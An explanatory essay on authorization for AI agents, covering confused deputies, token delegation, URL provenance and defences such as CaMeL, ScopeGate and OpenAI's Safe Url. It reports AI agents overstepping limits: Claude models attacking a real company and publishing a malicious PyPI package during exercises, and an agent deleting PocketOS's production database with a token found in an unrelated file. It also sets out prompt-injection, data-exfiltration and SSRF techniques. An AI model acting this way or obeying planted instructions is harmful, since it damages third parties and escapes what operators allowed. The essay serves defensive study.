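Anthropic investigated this in two ways. In the first, researchers cut off the transcript at various points during the attack and inserted a question. When asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89 per cent of the time. When asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time and was otherwise unsure. When asked to assign probabilities to three explanations, it gave an average of 47 per cent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27 per cent to a system built for the exercise and 25 per cent to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

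The researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it extended to a real company's production system. Every time, the model conceded that its actions were not permitted. In one exchange, it had just put the probability that it was authorized at 95 per cent because it considered taking part in the exercise to be the authorization. It then said that it should have stopped when it realized the system was real. The wording of the second question hints at the right answer, so these replies do not prove that the model had known all along, but they suggest that it could have worked out the answer if something had prompted it to ask.

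When the researchers replayed key moments, the model's unprompted reasoning included questions about ownership or authorization in only 1.5 per cent of the re-runs.

The second method was a resampling experiment. The researchers took the transcript up to a chosen point, edited what the model had in front of it and let it continue from there. Another language model graded whether it acted against the real company. There were four versions:

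| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

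Evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model's reasoning indicates that it already believed this, which would explain the result. The gap between 69 and 67 per cent is a single run if each version was run 48 times, which would fit the percentages. The notice from the company's system removed most of the harmful actions but left a good deal of reading, and only the operator's note stopped everything.

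The model evidently responded to prohibitions, but it didn't require a grant of permission. It treated a target with the right name as permitted until something in the transcript ruled it out, whereas a program in a capability system can do nothing to a resource until somebody gives it a reference. The model's approach wrongly puts the burden of prohibiting access on the target's owner, since a company that has never heard of the exercise has no reason to post a notice about it.

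All four versions used the same company name, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the model being able to reach the site. A fifth version, with a differently named company on the same network, would have helped.

### How Anthropic revised its account

The July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic meant that the fault lay mainly in how people had set up the tests, and less in the model's dispositions. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they found was simulated. This explanation does not fit Opus 4.7 very well, because the same report noted that in all four runs the model came to recognize that the company's system was real and carried on regardless.

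In September Anthropic withdrew part of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they said they believed. It now found two kinds of misaligned behaviour across the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found Opus 4.7 mainly reckless, because the model had attacked a system it believed was real without checking whether it was allowed to. The configuration error remained the immediate cause, but Anthropic no longer treated it as most of the explanation.

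The new account also rests on limited evidence. A model's written reasoning doesn't always include what drove its choice, and Anthropic found that the model's answers to inserted questions changed with the wording. The resampled runs began deep inside a transcript in which the model had already spent many hours attacking things, and those earlier attacks may partly explain what it did next. All four original runs used the same model, the same real company and the same exercise, which instructed the model to break into something. The percentages therefore don't show how often agents in general would act on a near match, especially in office work. The comparison between the versions is firmer, because the same grader judged them all. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the transcripts for its own investigation.

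Researchers sampled the next step from several models at the point in the transcript where Opus 4.7 first found the real company. Opus 4.7 held back about 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 a little under half the time and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 82 per cent. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the later models were continuing a transcript that another model had written, and only for one turn. Still, they suggest that training can change how readily a model accepts a matching name as permission.

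### A package name that nobody had registered

A name can also refer to nothing. In another of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a certain package from PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. Anthropic reported in July that no such package existed. The model registered the name and published a malicious package under it, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the registry was simulated.

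The registry was real, and 15 outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that install new packages to examine them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

Unlike "Sophia Silva", which had too many candidates, this name had none, so the first person to register it could decide what it referred to. Anyone who then followed the setup instructions would have run the registrant's code with their own permissions. PyPI's names are readable, and a central authority keeps two packages from sharing one, but this doesn't protect an unregistered name. If the instructions had identified a package by the hash of its contents, as Wilcox-O'Hearn described, nothing the model published could have matched it.

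## Whose authority the agent uses

Once the agent has found the right spreadsheet and rows, whether it can delete them depends on the credential it sends with its request. It could plausibly use any of four credentials.

| Credential | Can the agent delete the rows? | Whom the service's log names | What else the agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's login | No | Maya | Anything Maya can do |
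| A token that Maya delegated | No | The agent, acting for Maya | Whatever Maya agreed to, within her own permissions |
| The agent's service account | Yes | The service account | Anything the account can do, for any user |
| An administrator's key, found in a file | Yes | The administrator | Anything the key allows |

An agent uses Maya's login when it works in her browser, or when a developer forwards it her session cookie, the string a browser sends to show that she has logged in. The service then can't tell the agent from Maya. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call this impersonation in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They compare it to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code.

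A delegated token avoids both problems. Under OAuth, a standard that many web services use, the service shows Maya the kinds of access, or scopes, that the agent is requesting and issues a separate token if she agrees. She can later cancel the token without changing her password. Even a token with an editing scope would not let the agent delete these rows, because Maya can't pass on a permission she doesn't have. But a scope usually covers a kind of operation, such as editing files, rather than a particular file, so the same token would let the agent edit every spreadsheet that Maya can.

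Teams often choose whatever is easiest to set up. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), they tend to start with a shared service account, then try a long-lived user token pasted into a configuration file, then a forwarded session cookie. All three work in testing. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

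### When the agent has permission and the user does not

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal definition of the confused deputy for agents. They draw a system's access rules as a graph whose points are users, agents, tools, files and databases. An arrow from one point to another means that the first may access or influence the second, and *R* is the set of all the arrows. Suppose a logged-in user starts a task and the agent accesses some target to carry it out. The agent is a confused deputy if

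(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In their example, an employee asks a company's agent, "show me all employee salaries." *R* contains no arrow from her to the personnel database, but it contains one from the agent, which needs the database for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, she sees everyone's salary. Her login is genuine, the agent's credential is valid, and the database correctly accepted it. According to Siu and colleagues, the agent should have acted with her permissions instead of its own.

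The definition fits Maya's case only if *R* has separate arrows for reading and deleting. She is allowed to read the supplier list, so *R* contains an arrow from her to it, and under the definition as written, nothing would be wrong with the deletion.

Siu and colleagues classify the salary query as a failure of "source authorization", their requirement that instructions come from an authenticated source. But the employee is authenticated, so by their own formula the query meets that requirement. If the query counts as coming from her and not from the agent, it instead breaks "data isolation", which lets information flow only along the arrows. A harness therefore can't detect a confused deputy just by confirming that an instruction came from the user. It also has to look up what that user may do to the target.

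Attackers exploited this gap at Instagram in 2026. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes how they asked Meta's AI support assistant to attach their own email address to someone else's account, then had a password reset sent to that address. They took over more than 20,000 accounts in about six weeks. A separate part of Meta's system should have verified that the address belonged to the account, but that check never ran. The article proposes a line of code that compares the account with the identity in the user's login session, which nothing typed into the chat can change.

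### Addresses that only the server can reach

A web address can cause the same failure. Many servers fetch addresses that outsiders give them, for instance to show a preview of a page. In server-side request forgery, an outsider gives the server an address inside its own network, such as `http://192.168.1.1/admin`. A firewall would block the outsider's own request, but the server's request starts behind the firewall and gets through. In Siu and colleagues' terms, there is an arrow to the address from the server but not from the outsider. The server's authority is again ambient, and it may come from the server's position in the network rather than from a credential.

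Attackers often target the address 169.254.169.254, which programs on the large cloud platforms can use to request credentials for the machine they run on. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Server Side Request Forgery* describes an attack in which an outsider got a poorly protected service to request a role's security credentials from this address.

Agents are exposed to this too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's application acts as a client and connects to servers that offer tools. MCP's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious server can exploit the login procedure. The server tells the client to log in and to fetch the login instructions from an address that actually returns cloud credentials. The client fetches from that address, and its later error messages may leak the response to the attacker.

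An address that passes a check before it is fetched can still lead to an internal machine. It may redirect there, or its domain may lead to a safe machine during the check and an internal one a moment later. The guidance therefore recommends blocking private address ranges, checking every redirect, and sending requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

Even without an attacker, an agent can use access that its user lacks. If Maya's agent runs inside the company's network and she pastes a link to an internal page that her own laptop can't open, the agent may fetch the page and show it to her.

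### What three toolkits check by default

The software that runs tool calls could stop such requests, but the three toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited leave this to the developer. The audit, from June 2026, covered fixed versions of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. To pass, a toolkit needed ordinary code, not another language model, that examines the actual values in a tool call before the call takes effect, and that refuses the call if the check fails or breaks down. By default, each toolkit does less than that:

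- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can add a step for human approval, but they have to set it up themselves.
- LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and runs it with the model's arguments. It pauses for a human only if the tool's author has programmed it to.
- Stripe's toolkit, which handles payments, limits the model to a list of permitted actions and to what the developer's key allows. Within those limits, it forwards the amount and the customer as the model wrote them. The audit did not cover any further checks on Stripe's own servers.

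Checking an argument's format can catch a malformed account number, but it can't distinguish a merchant's account from a thief's. Models sometimes propose calls they shouldn't. In a companion test, attackers' text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and 15 flagship models did so in 19 per cent.

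Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and checks each call against a policy written by the operator, the organization that runs the agent. ScopeGate blocks a call unless the tool is on the operator's list, any restricted argument has an approved value, and any payment falls between zero and a ceiling. Where the policy requires it, the call must also include a key that guards against making the same payment twice.

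The main test used a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default path carried it out in a mock payment system. ScopeGate refused the identical call because the attacker's account was not on the list. It also refused all 48 hand-written attempts to get around the policy. An early prototype had let one trick through, a payment whose amount was "not a number" and so did not count as exceeding the ceiling. A language model that was told the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorized attempts over 40 rounds, all of which failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls used to check whether it blocked too much.

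These results are good but unsurprising, since the operator's list already contained the right answer, and ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often the gate would interfere with legitimate work. Maya's case exposes a bigger gap, which is that the published decision procedure doesn't include a check on who asked for the action. If the operator has approved deletions from the supplier list because another task needs them, the gate will allow Maya's deletion too. An operator could load a separate policy for each user, but somebody would have to derive it from that user's permissions.

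### Tokens that a tool server may not pass on

When an agent reaches a service through an MCP tool server, the agent sends one credential to the tool server, and the tool server sends another to the service.

The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires the client to name the tool server when it requests a token, and requires the server to reject any token that was not issued for it (*Authorization*, 2026). The server also must not pass the client's token on. To call another service, it needs a separate token from that service's own authorization server (*Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026). *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) says the revision turns lessons from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements.

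Forwarding a token is risky because the service that receives it may wrongly assume that the tool server has already checked it. The service's logs may also name the wrong party, and someone with a stolen token can use the tool server as a relay. But the rule against forwarding tokens is hard to follow. rmcp-openapi-server's *Token passthrough violates MCP specification* records that the tool server forwarded tokens straight to the services behind it, and that its developers expected several problems if they changed this.

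If the tool server had forwarded a token that identified Maya, and the spreadsheet service had accepted it, the service would have checked her permissions and refused the deletion. The rule sensibly forbids forwarding the token and requires a separate one, but it does not specify whom the separate token must represent. If the tool server obtains one on Maya's behalf, with her consent, the service will still refuse the deletion. The tool server also complies with the rule if it uses the company's service account, but then it deletes the rows.

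Authorization is optional in the protocol. Tool servers that run on the user's machine usually take their credentials from the machine's environment, so the agent may get whatever credentials are stored there.

Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, an identifier also should not give authority over the resource it names. A tool server may give the agent an identifier for, say, a shopping cart, which the agent sends back in later calls. The server must not treat possession of the identifier as proof of who is calling. It should store each cart under its owner's verified identity, so that a stranger who guesses the identifier can't access the cart.

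### A token in an unrelated file

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software to car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data still seemed lost.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate testing setup, it found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request, and nine seconds later the production data and its backups were gone. The next morning, customers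 arrived to pick up cars, and the businesses had no record of them.

Crane complained that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but Crane's had the broadest access available, and the process for creating it had not made the choice obvious. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict which parts of an account a program can reach but not what it can do there. None of them is limited to changing domains, as Crane thought his was. Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays deletions requested by programs for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions from its dashboard.

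PocketOS doesn't fit Siu and colleagues' definition, because the company owned the volume and Crane was entitled to delete it himself, though he never asked for that. Bucci and colleagues offer a better explanation. When one permission covers many resources, whoever uses it has to name the intended resource separately, and they consider this separation the cause of confused deputies. Crane's token gave authority over everything in the account without designating any particular resource, so the agent supplied the volume's identifier, which carried no authority itself. It combined the two on a guess, writing afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, although a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. If the token had worked only for domains, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the volume.

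### Advice that an employee followed

An agent can also cause harm through someone else's authority. The Information reported in March 2026 that a software engineer at Meta had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the colleague followed the advice, and for two hours some engineers had access to systems they had no permission to see. There were other, unspecified causes, according to Meta's internal report. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

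A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Futurism, said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". That is fair as a description of the technical change, which the colleague made. Checking the agent's credentials at that point would not have blocked the change, because the agent made no request. But posting the answer was also an action, and the engineer had not approved it. Whether or not the agent had permission to change those systems, it could affect them through a person who did, which counts as authority in Miller and Shapiro's broad sense. A harness that required approval before posting could have stopped this answer, but it could not have determined whether the advice was sound.

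### Limiting the agent to its user's permissions

The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to limit the agent to the permissions that both it and its user hold, *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(user). The service account can read the supplier list, add rows and delete them, but Maya can only read it, so the agent can only read it for her. The employee who asked about salaries has no permission for the personnel database, so her query fails. This rules out the situation in Siu and colleagues' definition, provided the harness takes the user's identity from her login session and not from her messages, where anyone can claim to be the finance director.

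Limiting an agent to its user's permissions sometimes blocks too much. Limiting Tymshare's compiler to the customer's permissions would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording usage statistics. A company might want its agent to tell employees the average salary for their grade without letting them see anyone's individual pay. Developers have to make exceptions for such tasks, and each exception gives the agent authority that its user lacks.

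Sometimes this remedy fails because there is no user permission to check. When the agent adds new suppliers overnight, no user is present, so it has to rely on the service account alone. If a network address leads to an internal page that answers any machine behind the firewall, the harness can't look up Maya's permission because there is no record of which employees may open the page.

Even where it works, the remedy sets the agent's permissions by who the user is, not by what she asked for. Suppose Maya and the service account can also both edit her department's budget, send email in her name and delete years of her files. When she asks the agent to clean up a supplier list, the intersection includes all those permissions. If the agent misunderstands her, or follows text that a stranger planted in a document, it may delete her files, and the check will pass because Maya is allowed to delete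 them. In the second case, the stranger has used Maya's authority instead of the service account's.

Limiting the agent to the intersection of Crane's permissions and the token's would not have helped him either. Both had full control of his Railway account, including the right to delete the volume.

Narrowing the permissions to the task would help, but somebody has to know in advance which ones the task needs. Bucci and colleagues point out that an ordinary program's steps are specified beforehand, whereas an agent works out its steps as it goes, so the smallest sufficient set of permissions keeps changing. Limiting access by person is easier, because companies already keep lists of what each employee may do. But a support worker may be allowed both to read a customer's open tickets and to refund her last order. Stack Overflow argues that a token issued for summarizing the tickets should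 not work for the refund. The worker's permissions cover both actions, so the token itself would have to be limited to the task, as it is in some capability designs for agents.

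## Where the name came from

Limiting an agent to Maya's permissions does not show whether Maya chose the target. If text in a stranger's document leads her agent to a web address, the request looks the same as if she had typed the address herself. The harness can distinguish the two cases only if it records how each address reached the agent.

Suppose the agent is about to open a web page. It could have got the address in four ways.

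| Where the address came from | Who chose it | Could it contain Maya's private data? |
|---|---|---|
| Maya typed or pasted it | Maya, or whoever sent it to her | Only if she or the sender put it there |
| A search returned it | The search engine, answering the model's query | Unlikely, since the page existed before she asked |
| A fetched page contained it | The author of that page | Only if the author already had the data |
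| The model composed it | The model, influenced by everything it has read | Yes |

A language model can't reliably tell these apart, because it receives all four as text in one context. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted researchers who call this problem "role confusion". They found that an edit almost invisible to people can completely change which source the model attributes a passage to. The harness can tell them apart, because it puts each piece of text into the context and can record the origin as it does so.

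### How an address carries data out

When an agent requests a page, the site receives the whole address and usually logs it. A help page from OpenAI gives a harmless example, a car-search link that reveals to the search service that the user lives in London. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions for the model to add the user's email address to the end of a link and open it. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background while an image loads. The agent only needs permission to read web pages, not to send or edit anything.

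### Anthropic's rule for fetching pages

Anthropic offers developers a tool with which its Claude models can read web pages and PDF files. The tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* listed three sources that qualified:

- messages from the user
- results from tools that the developer runs
- results of earlier web searches and page fetches

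An address that Claude composes does not qualify. An address output by code run on Anthropic's servers does not qualify either, presumably because Claude could write a program that prints any address.

Suppose a page contains a planted instruction to fetch a link with Maya's salary added to the end. Even if the model is fooled and writes the tool call, the tool won't fetch the link, because the address with her salary in it has never appeared in the conversation.

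The rule is much weaker evidence of who chose an address. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, noted that "user messages" is a technical category. Many applications insert emails or documents into the user's message, so a stranger's link in one of them counts as the user's. Results from the developer's own tools have the same problem, since one of them may read an inbox. In effect, the rule establishes that the model didn't make up the address, but not that Maya chose it. Anthropic acknowledges a remaining risk and lets developers restrict the tool to listed domains, cap the number of fetches or turn it off.

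Users may enter text that someone else wrote. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt to run. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Any record of provenance would have shown that the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have helped.

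### Links inside fetched pages

The list of qualifying sources had a flaw. It included the results of earlier fetches, so the tool would accept any link inside a fetched page, even one an outsider had put there. In July, Willison (2026) reported in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used this flaw to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. It then removed the permission, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reported that the agent can no longer follow links on external pages.

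This makes the tool less useful, because someone who asks an agent to read a page often wants the linked pages read too, and now she has to paste those links herself or hope that a search finds them. But the repair rests on a sound distinction. Maya named the page, but that doesn't make its author's choice of links hers.

### Public addresses and relevant sites

OpenAI uses a different test for links that ChatGPT opens. A crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, builds an index of public web addresses. If the exact address is in that index, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that was public independently of the conversation probably doesn't contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect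 to an untrusted one, and because a strict list produces so many false alarms that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the defense as controlling the combination of two things an attacker needs, a way to influence the agent and an action that can do damage, such as following a link. The safeguard, called Safe Url, may show the user what information would leave the conversation and ask her to confirm. It also covers OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research.

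The two companies' rules give different results for Maya's spreadsheet link, which is not in any public index. If she types it, ChatGPT treats it as safe for that chat, as the security blog Embrace The Red understands the system in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. If the agent finds the link in an email, OpenAI's check should produce a warning or a refusal. Anthropic's tool would accept the link without a warning, provided the developer's own tool had read the email. But OpenAI's check lets an agent open any indexed page, including one with hostile instructions. OpenAI says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, and Embrace The Red adds that small leaks remain possible.

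Google's Chrome browser limits its agent's access by site, separately for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes one set of sites that the agent may read and a second set where it may also click and type. If Maya wants to compare prices at three shops and order from a fourth, only the fourth has to be in the second set. A gating function determines which sites are relevant to the task. It never receives untrusted web content, so a page's author can't communicate with it directly. A separate model, which doesn't receive that content either, checks each proposed action. Similarly, a classifier in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Chrome also restricts URLs that the model writes, opening them only if they are known and public.

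Chrome's design is closer to attenuation than the other two are, because it distinguishes reading from acting. But someone or something must still judge what is relevant, and Google wasn't initially confident of getting that right. The first version tracked only the writable set.

Permission for a site can also cover more than anyone intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, must be able to reach Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to those servers under an attacker's account. The upload succeeded because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now says an approved domain is better seen as a "capability grant", which covers every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy on the user's machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's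 own credential. The check couldn't be done on Anthropic's servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

### CaMeL: a plan first, then labelled data

Strangers can supply other kinds of names besides web addresses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that tracks where every value an agent handles came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how the design works. Suppose Maya writes, "Find Bob's email address in the general channel and tell him the meeting is at 3 pm."

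1. A privileged language model reads Maya's request, and none of the channel's messages. It writes a plan as a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To get the address out of the messages, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns only an email address.
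4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Text planted in the channel can't add a step, because the plan exists before any model reads the channel. It can still change a value, for example by giving a false address for Bob. The labels let a policy block messages to an address that came from an untrusted source. The list of readers can also stop the agent from sending Bob a file that only Maya may see.

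CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they are records about a value, not references that carry authority. They are more like the provenance tracking of Rajani and colleagues, and they also tend to block too much. A policy that blocks a false address from the channel also blocks Bob's real one, so Maya's request can't succeed.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and travel booking while the data they read contains planted instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With policy checks on, CaMeL resisted every attack but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5 per cent) with each of two models, about half as many as with the checks off. *AgentSys* (2026) found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, with no successful attacks and about 30 per cent of ordinary tasks completed.

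Planning before reading seems to provide most of the protection. Garby and colleagues paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each, and in 97 of the 144 pairs the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never include. With one model, CaMeL without policy checks resisted 138 of 141 attacks in runs of the other 47 pairs. So on these tasks the checks halved the agent's usefulness in order to stop the last few attacks. That may be worth it for a bank, since each of those attacks could move money.

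CaMeL is also slow. *Kairos* (2026) reports that, according to CaMeL's own paper, it uses about 2.8 times the input text and 2.7 times the output text of an ordinary agent. In later tests, *ToolFence* (2026) measured 82 seconds per task with CaMeL against 6 without a defence, and *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 seconds against 11 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. These papers propose competing defences, so their developers had less reason to tune CaMeL carefully. CaMeL's results also depend a good deal on setup. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the format. Its researchers had to add that information to get reasonable results.

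### Improvements since 2025

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before the agent runs any of it. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks this step, CaMeL would detect the problem only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT models every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planner, which can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

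Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only in the branch of a program that runs. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but the variable keeps its public label. Their programming language, LLMbda, prevents this leak and has a computer-checked proof that labelled data can't influence values it shouldn't. An agent written in LLMbda completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and it resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs where it was attacked.

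Some of the tasks depend on endorsement, which lets the plan state in advance that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular use, such as a payment amount from a bill. Three of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on what it finds, which is impossible without endorsement. Two of the three are difficult even with it.

The delay has also fallen. ToolFence, a separate design, has a model review only calls that don't match the expected plan, and it took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent. Other researchers have extended CaMeL to groups of agents and, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL is less suited to screen work because the planner has to write long plans that cover every window that might appear.

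### Permission to read, permission to obey

When Maya writes "Summarize this page," she names a page and asks the agent to read it. If the page also contains a request to email the summary to someone, her instruction doesn't cover the email. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as the confusion that would lead the agent to send it anyway, in which content that entered as data becomes a source of authority.

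One remedy is to give the agent that reads a document permission only to read it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to view a design document containing a planted instruction to push code into production. The text may influence the agent's reasoning, but the agent has no access to the code. If the task really requires a code change, a planning agent has to give a coding agent separate permission.

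Knowing that the source is reliable doesn't help much. Maya's company may run a wiki that she trusts and that every employee can edit. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) therefore holds that trust in a source doesn't authorize every instruction in it, and that any authority the source has is limited by the user's task and the governing policy.

But an agent that ignored everything a document recommended would be useless. Siu and colleagues discuss a cooking assistant whose user says "follow the recipe from this website". The assistant may buy the ingredients the recipe lists, but it should ignore any instruction on the page about which of the user's payment cards to use, because only the user may choose that. Under their formal definition, an action counts as prompt injection only if its instruction came from an unauthorized source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. Buying the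 ingredients serves the task, so it isn't prompt injection, even though the instruction came from an unauthorized source.

The second test is harder to carry out because attackers can make a harmful action look like part of the task, as the planted text did in Mellafe Zuvic's companion test.

### "Do what this page says"

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow the instructions in the document. Maya might give the agent an invoice and tell it to pay according to the instructions on it, or give it a setup guide and tell it to follow the steps.

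Defences that depend on telling data from instructions tend to fail when the request itself gives the data authority. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested a method of marking text as data inside the model. All the successful attacks involved a request to use the data as instructions, which the paper compares to a server that executes whatever code a visitor types. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses a pattern of activity inside the model to detect prompt injection. The pattern was weak or absent when the legitimate request gave a document authority. This makes sense, because the model is doing what the user asked when it follows the document.

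CaMeL has a related problem because it needs a plan before anyone reads the page. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs with policy checks off, the planner wrote a program that would carry out whichever action the file named, and the attacker's instructions got through. Their own agent's two failures came on a task that told it to make a payment as a file directed, after an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The label correctly recorded that the payment details came from the file, but the user had told the agent to look there. The same payment case was one of two successful attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues reported, and they placed it outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of what information tracking can do.

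Maya's instruction is better read as letting the page fill in details than as telling the agent to obey it. Her request and the company's rules set the limits, independently of the page. There is a fair argument for obeying, since Maya is entitled to spend her own money and people routinely let a bill determine how much they pay. But she may not have read the page or know who can edit it, and it may change between her reading and the agent's. A human assistant told to "do what this letter says" would pay an ordinary electricity bill, but would phone her if the letter asked for her savings.

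A harness can enforce that reading when the kind of task is known. If Maya asks the agent to update a supplier's entry as the supplier's page directs, the plan can allow changes to only that entry. The harness can accept a new telephone number from the page, but if the page supplies a new bank account, the harness can show Maya the account number and where it came from before saving it. A setup guide is harder to handle because the page determines which actions are needed as well as their details. The agent could list the steps for her approval, though this protects her only if she understands them.

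The limits need to be in the harness, because models don't reliably keep to limits that are only stated in words. *Semantic Overlays* reports a test in which the model had to follow a procedure from a document that would produce a certain string, but also had to never produce that string. Over six nearly identical versions of the request, the model resolved the conflict one way four times and the other way twice.

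## Which actions the instruction covers

Suppose Maya tells an agent to "Clean up this list" and types a link to her own department's supplier list, which she is allowed to edit. It's clear which list she means, but the agent still has to decide what to do to it. It could sort the rows, merge duplicate suppliers, or delete the ones that look inactive. Sorting does little harm. A wrong merge is harder to undo, because somebody has to work out which orders belonged to which company, and a deletion may be permanent.

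A capability would also limit which actions the agent can take, like the reference that let it add suppliers but not delete them. Maya's sentence sets no such limit. The model has to translate "clean up" into operations that the spreadsheet service offers, and deleting rows is one of them.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested vague verbs and vague targets separately. They built 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. When agents acted on an instruction that named its target precisely, they did what the user intended and nothing more in 68 per cent of runs. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 9 per cent. Making the action vaguer lowered the figure less, from 51 to 29 per cent. The vaguer versions also included hints that the system was in live use, so the verb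 may not account for the whole drop. If only one branch fits the description, an agent can often infer what the user wants done to it.

But the agents were worse at asking about actions than about targets. They asked more questions as the target became vaguer, whereas questions about the action peaked at the third of four levels of vagueness and then declined. The researchers suggest that when the target is missing, an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user meant, but a vague intention gives it nothing concrete to ask about. Agents also acted about as often when more damage was possible, in 64 per cent of runs on shared or production systems and 65.5 per cent on contained ones. The models were small or fairly old, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates.

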